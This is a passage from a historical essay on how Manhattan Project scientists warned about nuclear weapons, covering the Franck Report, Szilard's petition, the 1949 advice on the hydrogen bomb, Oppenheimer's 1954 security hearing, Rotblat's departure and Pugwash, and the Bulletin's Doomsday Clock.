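The rest of the argument was political. Franck and his colleagues held that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. Even if agreement was impossible, an attack would start the race early, when the United States would benefit from delaying it and building up its lead. They proposed instead showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They wrote that the country might still use it against Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

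Physicists had no special means of judging whether other countries would be trusting, so a reader in 1945 should have given that forecast less weight than the one about those countries' progress. The scientists' technical forecast was also partly wrong. They expected that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist "ten years hence", and they doubted that the first bombs, which they thought would be small and inefficient, would break Japan's will to fight. Five weeks later, the first test, in New Mexico, produced an explosion of about 20,000 tons. Nobody at Los Alamos could be sure of the yield beforehand either, but the Chicago scientists were further from the design work and had based part of their case on a guess about the yield.

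Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, attacks the whole Franck Report as incoherent for calling the bomb both an unprecedented danger and too weak to impress Japan. This is only partly fair, because a handful of bombs might add little to the damage in cities that were already burning, while hundreds could destroy a country. His stronger argument is that the arms race had already begun. Citing the historian David Holloway, he writes that Stalin stepped up his programme as soon as he learned of the American bomb, before anyone had used it. Franck's group knew the laboratory's secrets but was mistaken about how much Moscow already knew, and its plan to delay the race rested on that mistake.

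Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he had to leave it with an assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. Compton had attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of the next. Officials also made the group's position sound more absolute than it was. The historian Peter Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Compton and Stimson's assistant George Harrison both left out the conditions under which Franck's group would have accepted an attack. A censor later inked over a full sentence of the report and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand". Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a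 kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

### The Scientific Panel

The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. When Stimson's office asked them about the first use of the bomb, they replied on 16 June in two pages that Oppenheimer signed. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed, but said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting their suggestions. Five days later, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on military use. Truman's only step towards consulting Russia was to tell Stalin in July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual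 destructive force.

The panel had answered a different question from the one Franck's group had raised. It considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) explain in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the Chicago scientists wanted to show the bomb to America's allies and other friendly nations to prepare for international control. A demonstration could serve that purpose even if Japan did not surrender.

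The panel ended its reply by saying that its members, as "scientific men", had no proprietary rights over atomic energy and "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that it raised. This was true, and Franck's group had opened with a similar disclaimer. But a few lines earlier the panel had judged one of those problems, whether a demonstration would end the war. That depended mainly on how Japan's leaders would respond, and the four physicists knew no more about this than other well-informed Americans. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

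Physics could have settled part of the question. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the light of an explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left nothing to show its power. A bomb on one of the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been visible from the city and left burned and fallen trees over an area three kilometres across. They think such an explosion might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities did. The panel gave Stimson's office only its conclusion, with no analysis of this kind.

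The panel's members may well have meant the disclaimer modestly, but officials treated their answer as an authoritative scientific judgment. R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's recording secretary, later dismissed the scientists' petition, saying that the panel already represented them. Oppenheimer also applied the principle unevenly. Kirstein reports that Oppenheimer kept Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos because he thought scientists should not try to influence policy, only weeks after he had signed a recommendation on how to use the bomb. The Interim Committee had asked the panel for a report on future atomic research, but *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 17 August, also gave the panel's opinions on national security. On balance, the panel exercised the authority it disclaimed, and a listener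 who took the disclaimer seriously should have given its view of the demonstration little extra weight.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard had been trying to reach the president since March, when he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died without seeing it. In May, Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard brought a letter claiming that only the scientists working on the bomb could evaluate the situation the country would face in a few years. Newman finds the claim arrogant, and it went well beyond anything Franck's group or Oppenheimer's panel claimed. Byrnes refused to give the memorandum to Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum.

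By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. In a cover letter of 4 July, he reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and wrote that the scientists would have less excuse for silence. The first version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and drew 59 signatures in Chicago. To win more support, he rewrote it in calmer language. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

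Seventy people signed this final version, including Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner. Some historians give a figure of 155, which appears to include separate petitions from the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kirstein counted 87 names on those petitions. Some at Oak Ridge disagreed strongly. George Parker, a chemist there, wanted the bomb used without warning and argued that it would help to tame Russia. He and a colleague accused Szilard of endangering security.

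Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago staff in July. Of about 250 scientists, 150 answered, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). They chose among five procedures, and Daniels reported the result to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
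| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Hold a public experimental demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

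This result can be reported as 85% against simply using the bomb to best military effect, or as 61% in favour of some military use in Japan. Only 13% chose an option that ruled out military use. The interpretation depends largely on what the biggest group meant by a "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that the term could mean a limited attack on a military target, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a full range of targets. A respondent who meant a limited attack would not have seen Hiroshima as what he voted for.

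The petition took almost two weeks to reach Stimson's office. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy sealed in an envelope for those authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of Groves, on 24 July. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the same day the War Department issued the order to bomb Japan once the weapons were ready. Groves held the petition until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where officials decided that forwarding it to the White House would serve "no useful purpose". Truman was on his way home from Potsdam when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

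It is hard to establish whether the signers suffered for signing. On 4 July Groves (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a past meeting with Szilard because he wanted grounds to act against Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the archives, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate against the signers. Kirstein reads the lists as evidence of continued surveillance, but not of a purge.

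### Could the warnings have changed the decision?

Historians disagree about this partly because they disagree about why the United States used the bomb. The Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* contrasts two accounts. Herbert Feis wrote in 1961 that Truman aimed to end the war quickly with few American deaths, while Gar Alperovitz stressed diplomatic reasons in 1965. If Feis was right, the scientists needed to show that some other course would end the war as fast, and they had little evidence that it would. If Alperovitz was right, their warning that the bomb would alarm Moscow may have been irrelevant, since an effect on Moscow was part of the reason for using it.

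Bernstein emphasises that officials assumed they would use the bomb. After Germany's defeat, he writes, only one high-ranking official in Washington, Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson, asked whether the plan might change. On his account, the Chicago scientists were arguing against a decision that officials considered settled.

Alex Wellerstein goes further in his 2025 book on Truman, which Ross (2026) reviewed in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*. Wellerstein argues that Truman hardly made a decision, since he let the project proceed without his direction. Truman's one real intervention came when Stimson persuaded him to spare Kyoto, and he seems to have come away believing that Hiroshima was a military target rather than a city of civilians. After Nagasaki he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and gave the killing of so many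 people as his reason.

If Wellerstein is right, Truman didn't realize that the bomb would be used on a city, which every scientist in Chicago took for granted. A petition that reached him might therefore have mattered more than Bernstein's account suggests. But Szilard had softened the passage that would have told him. In the first version he wrote of "the destruction of Japanese cities"; in the final one he wrote only of "attacks by atomic bombs", though he warned that American cities might one day be in danger. Truman could have read the final version and still thought of Hiroshima as an army base.

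Even if officials had accepted the petition's conditions, it might not have stopped the bombing. Kirstein mainly argues that the dissenters never opposed the bomb unconditionally. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. An official could have argued that this met Szilard's main condition, though the terms left the emperor's future unclear and did not mention the bomb. The warnings probably came too late and asked for too little to prevent the bombing, but Truman's reaction after Nagasaki is a reason not to treat the outcome as certain. Stimson's success over Kyoto suggests that influence depended on direct access to the president, which a scientist inside the project did not have.

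### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later the scientists had a much better channel. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, had a legal role advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort to build the "super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off hydrogen fusion. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and from State Department and intelligence officials. The members also knew things that an outside critic could not, such as the size of the American stockpile and how little anyone yet understood about making the super work.

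The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported other work on atomic weapons, recommending studies of how to produce more nuclear material and more work on weapons for the battlefield. But none of its members would endorse a high-priority effort on the super, or hydrogen bomb. They said that only a full test could show whether a design would work, though they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. They also said that once the problem of ignition was solved, adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, would make the explosion larger, limited only by how much the carrier could carry. They expected a bomb some hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones, but were unsure whether it would destroy more area per dollar.

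The members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong then, but disagreed about what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed an annex saying that the country should never build the super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They argued that the United States could set an example by holding back, and that if the Russians built one anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal.

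Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made the American commitment depend on other countries. They wanted the president to invite the world to join a pledge not to build such weapons, and argued that the United States could probably detect a rival's progress before it led to a test. This was useful advice from physicists, because the value of a pledge depends partly on whether violations can be detected.

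By law, the committee was to advise on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*), but in the annexes its members went beyond that. Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had disclaimed political competence in 1945, now wrote openly about world opinion and genocide. This was more honest, because readers could judge their estimate of the bomb's prospects separately from their view of whether to build it. The estimate held up well, as the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The advisers had also thought it "by no means certain" that Russia would produce a super within a decade. Russia tested one in 1955, though nobody can say whether it would have done so if the Americans had held back.

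The commissioners split three to two in favour of the committee's advice. Truman then asked three officials to review the question, and met them on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he decided to go ahead and announced the decision that day. Wellerstein counts this among Truman's missteps, and says Truman made many of them under anti-communist pressure at home.

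The government had asked its official advisers for their opinion, and they agreed that a crash programme was wrong, but their opposition delayed it by about three months. The government was much more willing to follow their advice where it suited the military, and in the following years it expanded its production of nuclear material and built battlefield weapons. The Scientific Panel had a similar experience in 1945, when officials accepted its view on using the bomb but largely ignored its advice to consult the allies.

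The advisers could not take their case to the public either. In 1945 the physicist Henry Smyth had written in the *General Summary* of the government's own report on the bomb that the people should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. But the public learned of the decision only after Truman had made it, and the committee's report stayed secret until 1974. Oppenheimer, who remained the committee's chairman until 1952, warned on television shortly after Truman's announcement that the country was making such decisions on the basis of secret facts, but he could not say what those facts were.

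### "Technically sweet"

In 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the super, found a much better design. It used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer stopped resisting, and explained in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", while the new one was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He also said that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He thought this had happened with the atomic bomb.

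The remark is troubling because the moral objection still applied to the better design. Oppenheimer had signed a statement that nobody should ever build the bomb, and a weapon of genocide is worse if it works. Part of his change of mind was reasonable. If the bomb was easier to make than he had thought, the Russians were more likely to make it, and an American refusal would achieve less. But he said that the new design had ended the argument, and did not say that it had changed his estimate of what the Russians would do.

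Oppenheimer's testimony is weak evidence of his motives, because he was speaking to people who suspected him of having obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and it suited him to present his doubts as mostly technical. His colleagues' behaviour is better evidence. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil in any light, went back to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 and worked on calculations for it, before anyone had found the design that Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". Loyalty to the president's decision may explain this as well as curiosity does. Still, the pleasure of solving a hard problem is a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, and no disclosure form would record it. That pleasure may weaken an insider's objections just as the danger he warned about becomes real.

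### The hearing of 1954

After leaving the committee, Oppenheimer kept a consulting contract and his security clearance. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. But Nichols also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, on moral grounds and by claiming it was not feasible, and had kept opposing it after Truman's decision.

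The charge that Oppenheimer had called the hydrogen bomb unfeasible fits badly with the committee's report, in which he and his colleagues put the chance of success within five years at better than even. There was some evidence for the charge, since he had written to Conant before the October meeting, "I am not sure the miserable thing will work." But advisers ordinarily share such doubts in private letters, and it was less usual to treat them as evidence about whether a man was a security risk.

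A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the documents that the Commission's lawyer used against him because they had no clearance. Part of the case was unrelated to his advice. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's suggestion that scientists might pass information to the Soviet Union. That lie could have worried a cautious official, whatever the official thought of the hydrogen bomb.

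Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added that, on grounds of wisdom and judgement, it would be wiser not to grant clearance. He knew the programme as well as anyone, so his testimony carried weight. He also had an interest in the result, since he blamed Oppenheimer for delaying the project he had spent years promoting. Many physicists never forgave him for testifying, which makes it more likely that he was sincere but does not show that he was a good judge of Oppenheimer's wisdom.

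Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war, told the board that it should not be judging a man for expressing strong opinions. The board still voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them, and they thought the project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support. Under this standard, any adviser would risk losing clearance by giving unwelcome advice, or by giving welcome advice without enthusiasm.

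On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. They based their decision on Oppenheimer's associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character, and said they did not hold his opinions on the hydrogen bomb against him. Smyth, by then a commissioner, cast the dissenting vote. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse.

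Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but lost his access to secrets, which had made his advice on weapons valuable. His inside knowledge gradually went out of date, as any former insider's does. The public did learn something about his earlier advice from the hearing. He had read part of Fermi and Rabi's annex aloud there, and when the Atomic Energy Commission published the transcript that June, outsiders could see for the first time that two government advisers had called the hydrogen bomb evil.

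Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision against him because the Commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. She did not reassess the evidence, though she said later evidence had only further confirmed his loyalty.

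## Atomic scientists who warned from outside: the Bulletin and those who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944, nearly seven months before the first test. He gave up his access to atomic secrets almost ten years before the government took Oppenheimer's away. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Rotblat learned most of what made him leave while he was inside, so his example only partly supports the view that outsiders see moral questions more clearly.

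### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat had joined because of Hitler. In a later essay, which Miller (2005) quotes, he recalls convincing himself that the Allies needed the bomb only to threaten retaliation, so that Germany would not use one.

In March 1944 Rotblat was at dinner with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

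Rotblat still stayed another nine months. He says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he was very unhappy but could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of news that reached him through Chadwick late in 1944. An American intelligence team had entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project.

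So his change of mind had little to do with distance from the project. He had heard the general in charge speak privately about the Soviets, and he knew of a secret intelligence finding. No outsider could have known either in 1944. Unlike other insiders, he acted when his original reason for joining no longer applied.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier in which agents claimed that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission and for reasons unrelated to the project. The agents had invented conversations and given them dates, which made them easy to disprove. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving,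 and officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat's departure from the project could have been a costly signal, but his colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was anxious about his wife, so they could not read it as a warning about the bomb. He campaigned against nuclear weapons from soon after the war, but his reasons for leaving did not appear in print until *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), an essay for the *Bulletin* in which, according to its heading, he would tell them "for the first time". The order to keep quiet is a better explanation for his silence about those reasons during the war than for his silence over the next forty years.

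His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than this "moralistic account", though no less noble. Chadwick saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back, and Rotblat went on to lead the nuclear physics department at Liverpool. The cover story may also have been partly true, since his wife, Tola, had last written to him in December 1939. He learned in 1945 that she had not survived the war. If he also had other reasons to go home, leaving was less of a sacrifice and is weaker evidence of how strongly he objected to the bomb.

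Rotblat's later career is better evidence. After Hiroshima, he decided to give up academic nuclear physics for medicine. When he applied for a post at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, Chadwick told him that he was close to being elected to the Royal Society and that taking the job would end his chances. Rotblat took it anyway, and the Society did not elect him until he was 86.

### Why the others stayed

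After Rotblat said he was leaving, he could not discuss with colleagues why they stayed, so he pieced together their reasons from earlier and much later conversations. He writes that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the end of the war, because the bomb might save many American lives by ending it sooner. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared for their careers if they took a stand. Rotblat adds that most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

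The test took place three weeks before Hiroshima. By then military planners had chosen the targets and trained the crews, so a scientist who waited to argue until he knew whether the bomb worked had in practice given up the argument.

Rotblat wrote this four decades later about people who had not done what he did, which is a reason for caution about the motives he gives them. But other evidence supports what he says about curiosity. When Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in 1945, the staff wrote in a formal letter of thanks that they had drawn "much more satisfaction from our work than our consciences ought to have allowed us". They wrote this at the time, so hindsight cannot have influenced it much. The historian Steven Shapin, who quotes the letter in the London Review of Books, thinks the scientists' enjoyment of the work kept them from reflecting much on its morality. Hans Bethe, who directed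 the laboratory's theoretical work, called Los Alamos the great time of its scientists' lives. Fear for one's career is harder to confirm as a motive, because few people admit to it.

Some reasons for staying were good. Someone with no tie to the laboratory could have thought that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan and that this justified finishing it. Shapin also describes scientists who told the writer Mary Palevsky that the new United Nations needed to know such a weapon existed. One of her subjects, the physicist Herbert York, complained that the first thing later critics learn about the war is how it ended, which was the last thing he learned. But Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat had worked in, came to regret not leaving with him.

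Rotblat didn't claim to see more clearly than his colleagues. He ended the essay by saying he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The scientists' lobby

Most of the scientists who warned the public in 1945 had stayed on the project until the bombs fell. They had an advantage that Franck's group had lacked, because Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked. People could see that the scientists who built it had been right about its power, and were more willing to listen to them about other things.

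The political scientist John Mark Hansen describes in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* how atomic scientists formed associations, gave lectures and took their case to politicians. One of the first groups was the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started its *Bulletin*, which first appeared on 10 December 1945. Its early editors were scientists from the Metallurgical Laboratory who were still bound by Army secrecy. They gradually became outsiders as they returned to ordinary university work.

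By then they were fighting a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson had introduced in October with the War Department's support. It would have put a part-time commission in charge of atomic energy, allowed military officers to run the programme, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's committee at first held only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, while Szilard and many younger scientists campaigned against it. Both sides included scientists who had built the bomb, so that experience could not settle who was right.

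The bill's opponents had a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. Army secrecy kept them from publishing their research or discussing it freely, so they stood to gain better working lives from civilian control, which they also believed would make the country safer. This conflict matters less here than it would for a claim about how bombs work, because members of Congress could judge for themselves whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme.

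The May-Johnson bill stalled. Congress instead passed one from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put five civilian commissioners in charge, as the campaigners wanted. But the scientists lost much of their case against secrecy, because the act also made almost all information about atomic weapons secret unless the commissioners released it, and allowed the death penalty for the worst offences. The commissioners then oversaw a large expansion of the arsenal.

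The scientists' larger aim was international control. In March 1946 the new Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a short book of essays that sold about 100,000 copies. The contributors included Oppenheimer, Bethe, Szilard and Einstein, as well as the commander of the US Army Air Forces and the columnist Walter Lippmann. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan.

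No physicist could know that the world had to unite or perish, as the book's title claimed. The United States and the Soviet Union failed that year to agree at the United Nations on a plan to control atomic energy. In the eighty years since, the world has had neither a common government nor a nuclear war. Luck may be part of the reason, so this doesn't prove that the danger was small, but the choice was less stark than the title suggested.

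### Secrecy and ageing knowledge

People further from the government could say things about the hydrogen bomb that Oppenheimer, as an official adviser, could not. Shapin writes that after Truman's decision in January 1950, Bethe, by then only a consultant at Los Alamos, said openly that the bomb would be a means of exterminating whole populations and that building it would be a terrible error. But the government still restricted what he could publish. That spring, Atomic Energy Commission officials had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because they objected to technical details in his article.

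Bethe had been free to speak as an outsider, but after the Korean War began he worked intensively on the bomb he had condemned. He reasoned that if such a weapon was possible, the Soviets would have it too, and he hoped to find that it was impossible. He also thought he might be "a force for disarmament" if he was around Los Alamos. Years later he wrote, "I still have the feeling I have done the wrong thing." Anyone who had taken his public warning as a promise not to work on the bomb would have been disappointed, but what he had said about its effects was still true.

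By 1954 Rotblat's inside knowledge was ten years old. In March of that year the Americans exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, in the Bravo test. It was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and it covered a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone in radioactive dust. The BBC invited Rotblat to explain on its programme *Panorama* how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic bomb. A few months later, at a conference, he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust and found that about 60% of it was isotopes of rare-earth elements, which splitting uranium produces in large amounts and fusion does not.

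Rotblat concluded that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission. It must have worked in three stages, with an atomic explosion setting off fusion, and the fusion splitting more uranium. According to Brown, he also realised that on television he had underestimated the weapon's power by orders of magnitude. He wrote a report without inside knowledge. It became public despite official opposition, just as the British cabinet was secretly deciding to build hydrogen bombs. The government worried that the Americans would mistake the report for another leak by a former Manhattan Project physicist.

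Rotblat's knowledge from 1944 was not enough to describe a bomb of 1954, but his training let him understand the dust when someone showed it to him. He could analyse the bomb because the Americans could not hide a test that scattered debris over the Pacific. An untested design would have left him nothing to analyse.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had also appeared on *Panorama*, and he and Rotblat became friends. On 9 July 1955 Russell presented a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Rotblat was one of the eleven signatories, and Russell relied on him to answer reporters' questions.

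The signatories addressed both sides of the Cold War and said they were speaking as human beings rather than as members of any nation, which a government adviser would have found hard to do. They also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". If knowledge had made those men gloomy, people who knew less would have good reason to worry. But the signatories offered no survey of experts, and Teller, who knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone, drew the opposite conclusion about what to do with them.

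In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton brought scientists from both blocs together in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. Rotblat was central to organising the conferences that followed, which The New York Review of Books describes as among the few occasions when scientists of all nations could discuss nuclear questions. Because participants came as individuals, they could try out ideas without committing their governments. Some also advised those governments, so they had more recent knowledge than Rotblat, though they could not share all of it.

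The Pugwash meetings were less equal than they looked, because Soviet scientists could travel only with official permission. When one of them favoured a proposal, a Western physicist needed to know whether he was hearing a private opinion or a government's message, though either could be useful. In 1995 the Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation.

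### "The physicists have known sin"

Some of the scientists' critics suspected that their remorse was a form of boasting. These critics usually have in mind a remark from a lecture Oppenheimer gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947. In the published text, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that "in some sort of crude sense" the physicists "have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". He thought that radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war. But he said that the physics of the bomb had come straight out of the physicists' laboratories and journals, and that they felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for it. He also made fun of his colleagues a little, saying that nowhere had this troubled sense of responsibility been "more prolix" than among those who worked on atomic weapons.

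*Time* magazine reported Oppenheimer's lecture as a frank admission of science's guilt, a blunter claim than he had made. Some Manhattan Project physicists objected to the line. PSR Arizona's *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (2023) notes that he never retracted it but later showed no sense of guilt about the bombing itself.

The best-known retort is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs: "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Shapin takes it from the memoir of von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam, published in 1976, nineteen years after von Neumann died. Ulam wrote that von Neumann "used to say" it, and mentioned it in connection with Oppenheimer's picture of himself as a destroyer of worlds, an image from the Bhagavad Gita. The quote therefore depends on Ulam's memory alone, and von Neumann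 may never have meant it as an answer to the 1947 lecture.

Still, von Neumann's suspicion of Oppenheimer was fair. According to a letter in Physics Today, Oppenheimer often claimed not to want the title of father of the atomic bomb, but was also frequently proud of his part in it. Recognition is a secondary interest, and confessing to a very large sin is one way to get it. But von Neumann wasn't neutral, because he went on working on weapons and had reason to be impatient with other people's guilt. Oppenheimer's motives also don't change what a bomb does to a city, and he could describe that accurately even if he was vain.

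After the war, Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. In Shapin's version, Truman replied that it would all come out in the wash, and told his staff not to let "that crybaby" in again. In Hansen's version, Truman reminded him that it was the president who had decided to drop the bombs. Either way, the confession seems to have reduced his influence.

The retort fits Rotblat badly. He agreed to give a false reason for leaving and waited forty years to publish the true one, which someone seeking credit would be unlikely to do.

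### Authority in physics and opinions on politics

When the *Bulletin* reprinted Oppenheimer's lecture in 1948, its editors based his "authority to speak" on his years of teaching physics, his leadership in the Manhattan Project and his post at the Institute for Advanced Study. The lecture was about physics and society, but only physics was his profession. Oppenheimer knew this. Shapin quotes him saying on another occasion that studying physics "does not make philosopher-kings".

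The objection is sound, but it does not mean the scientists should have kept to physics. Political choices about the bomb depended on whether other countries could build one and whether any defence would work. Voters who thought America could keep the secret for a generation would have chosen badly, and the physicists could correct them. The physicists went too far when they presented world government as if it followed from the same facts.

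The *Bulletin* reduced the problem by publishing people who disagreed with its founders, so readers could see that the physicists were not united. In 1950, for example, it printed an article by Teller calling scientists back to the weapons laboratories.

### Is the Doomsday Clock a measurement?

The *Bulletin*'s most famous warning is a clock that the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, drew for the cover of the June 1947 issue. She set its hands at seven minutes to midnight, which stands for catastrophe, largely because that looked right on the page. After the Soviet test of 1949, Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, and he continued to decide its position until he died in 1973. The *Bulletin* has now reset the clock 27 times, according to its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). These are some of the settings.

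| Year | Time to midnight | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning most nuclear tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | New nuclear dangers, with climate change added |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Hopes for arms and climate agreements |
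| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate, biological threats and AI |

Critics rightly say that the Clock is not a measurement. No formula turns warheads and temperatures into minutes, and nobody can say what probability of disaster corresponds to 85 seconds. In The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026), the *Bulletin*'s chief executive, Alexandra Bell, says that the Clock does not predict the future but assesses present conditions. That assessment combines the danger with the response to it. University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands also move according to whether anyone has taken steps against the threats. If governments did nothing for a year, the hands could move closer to midnight even though the danger had not changed.

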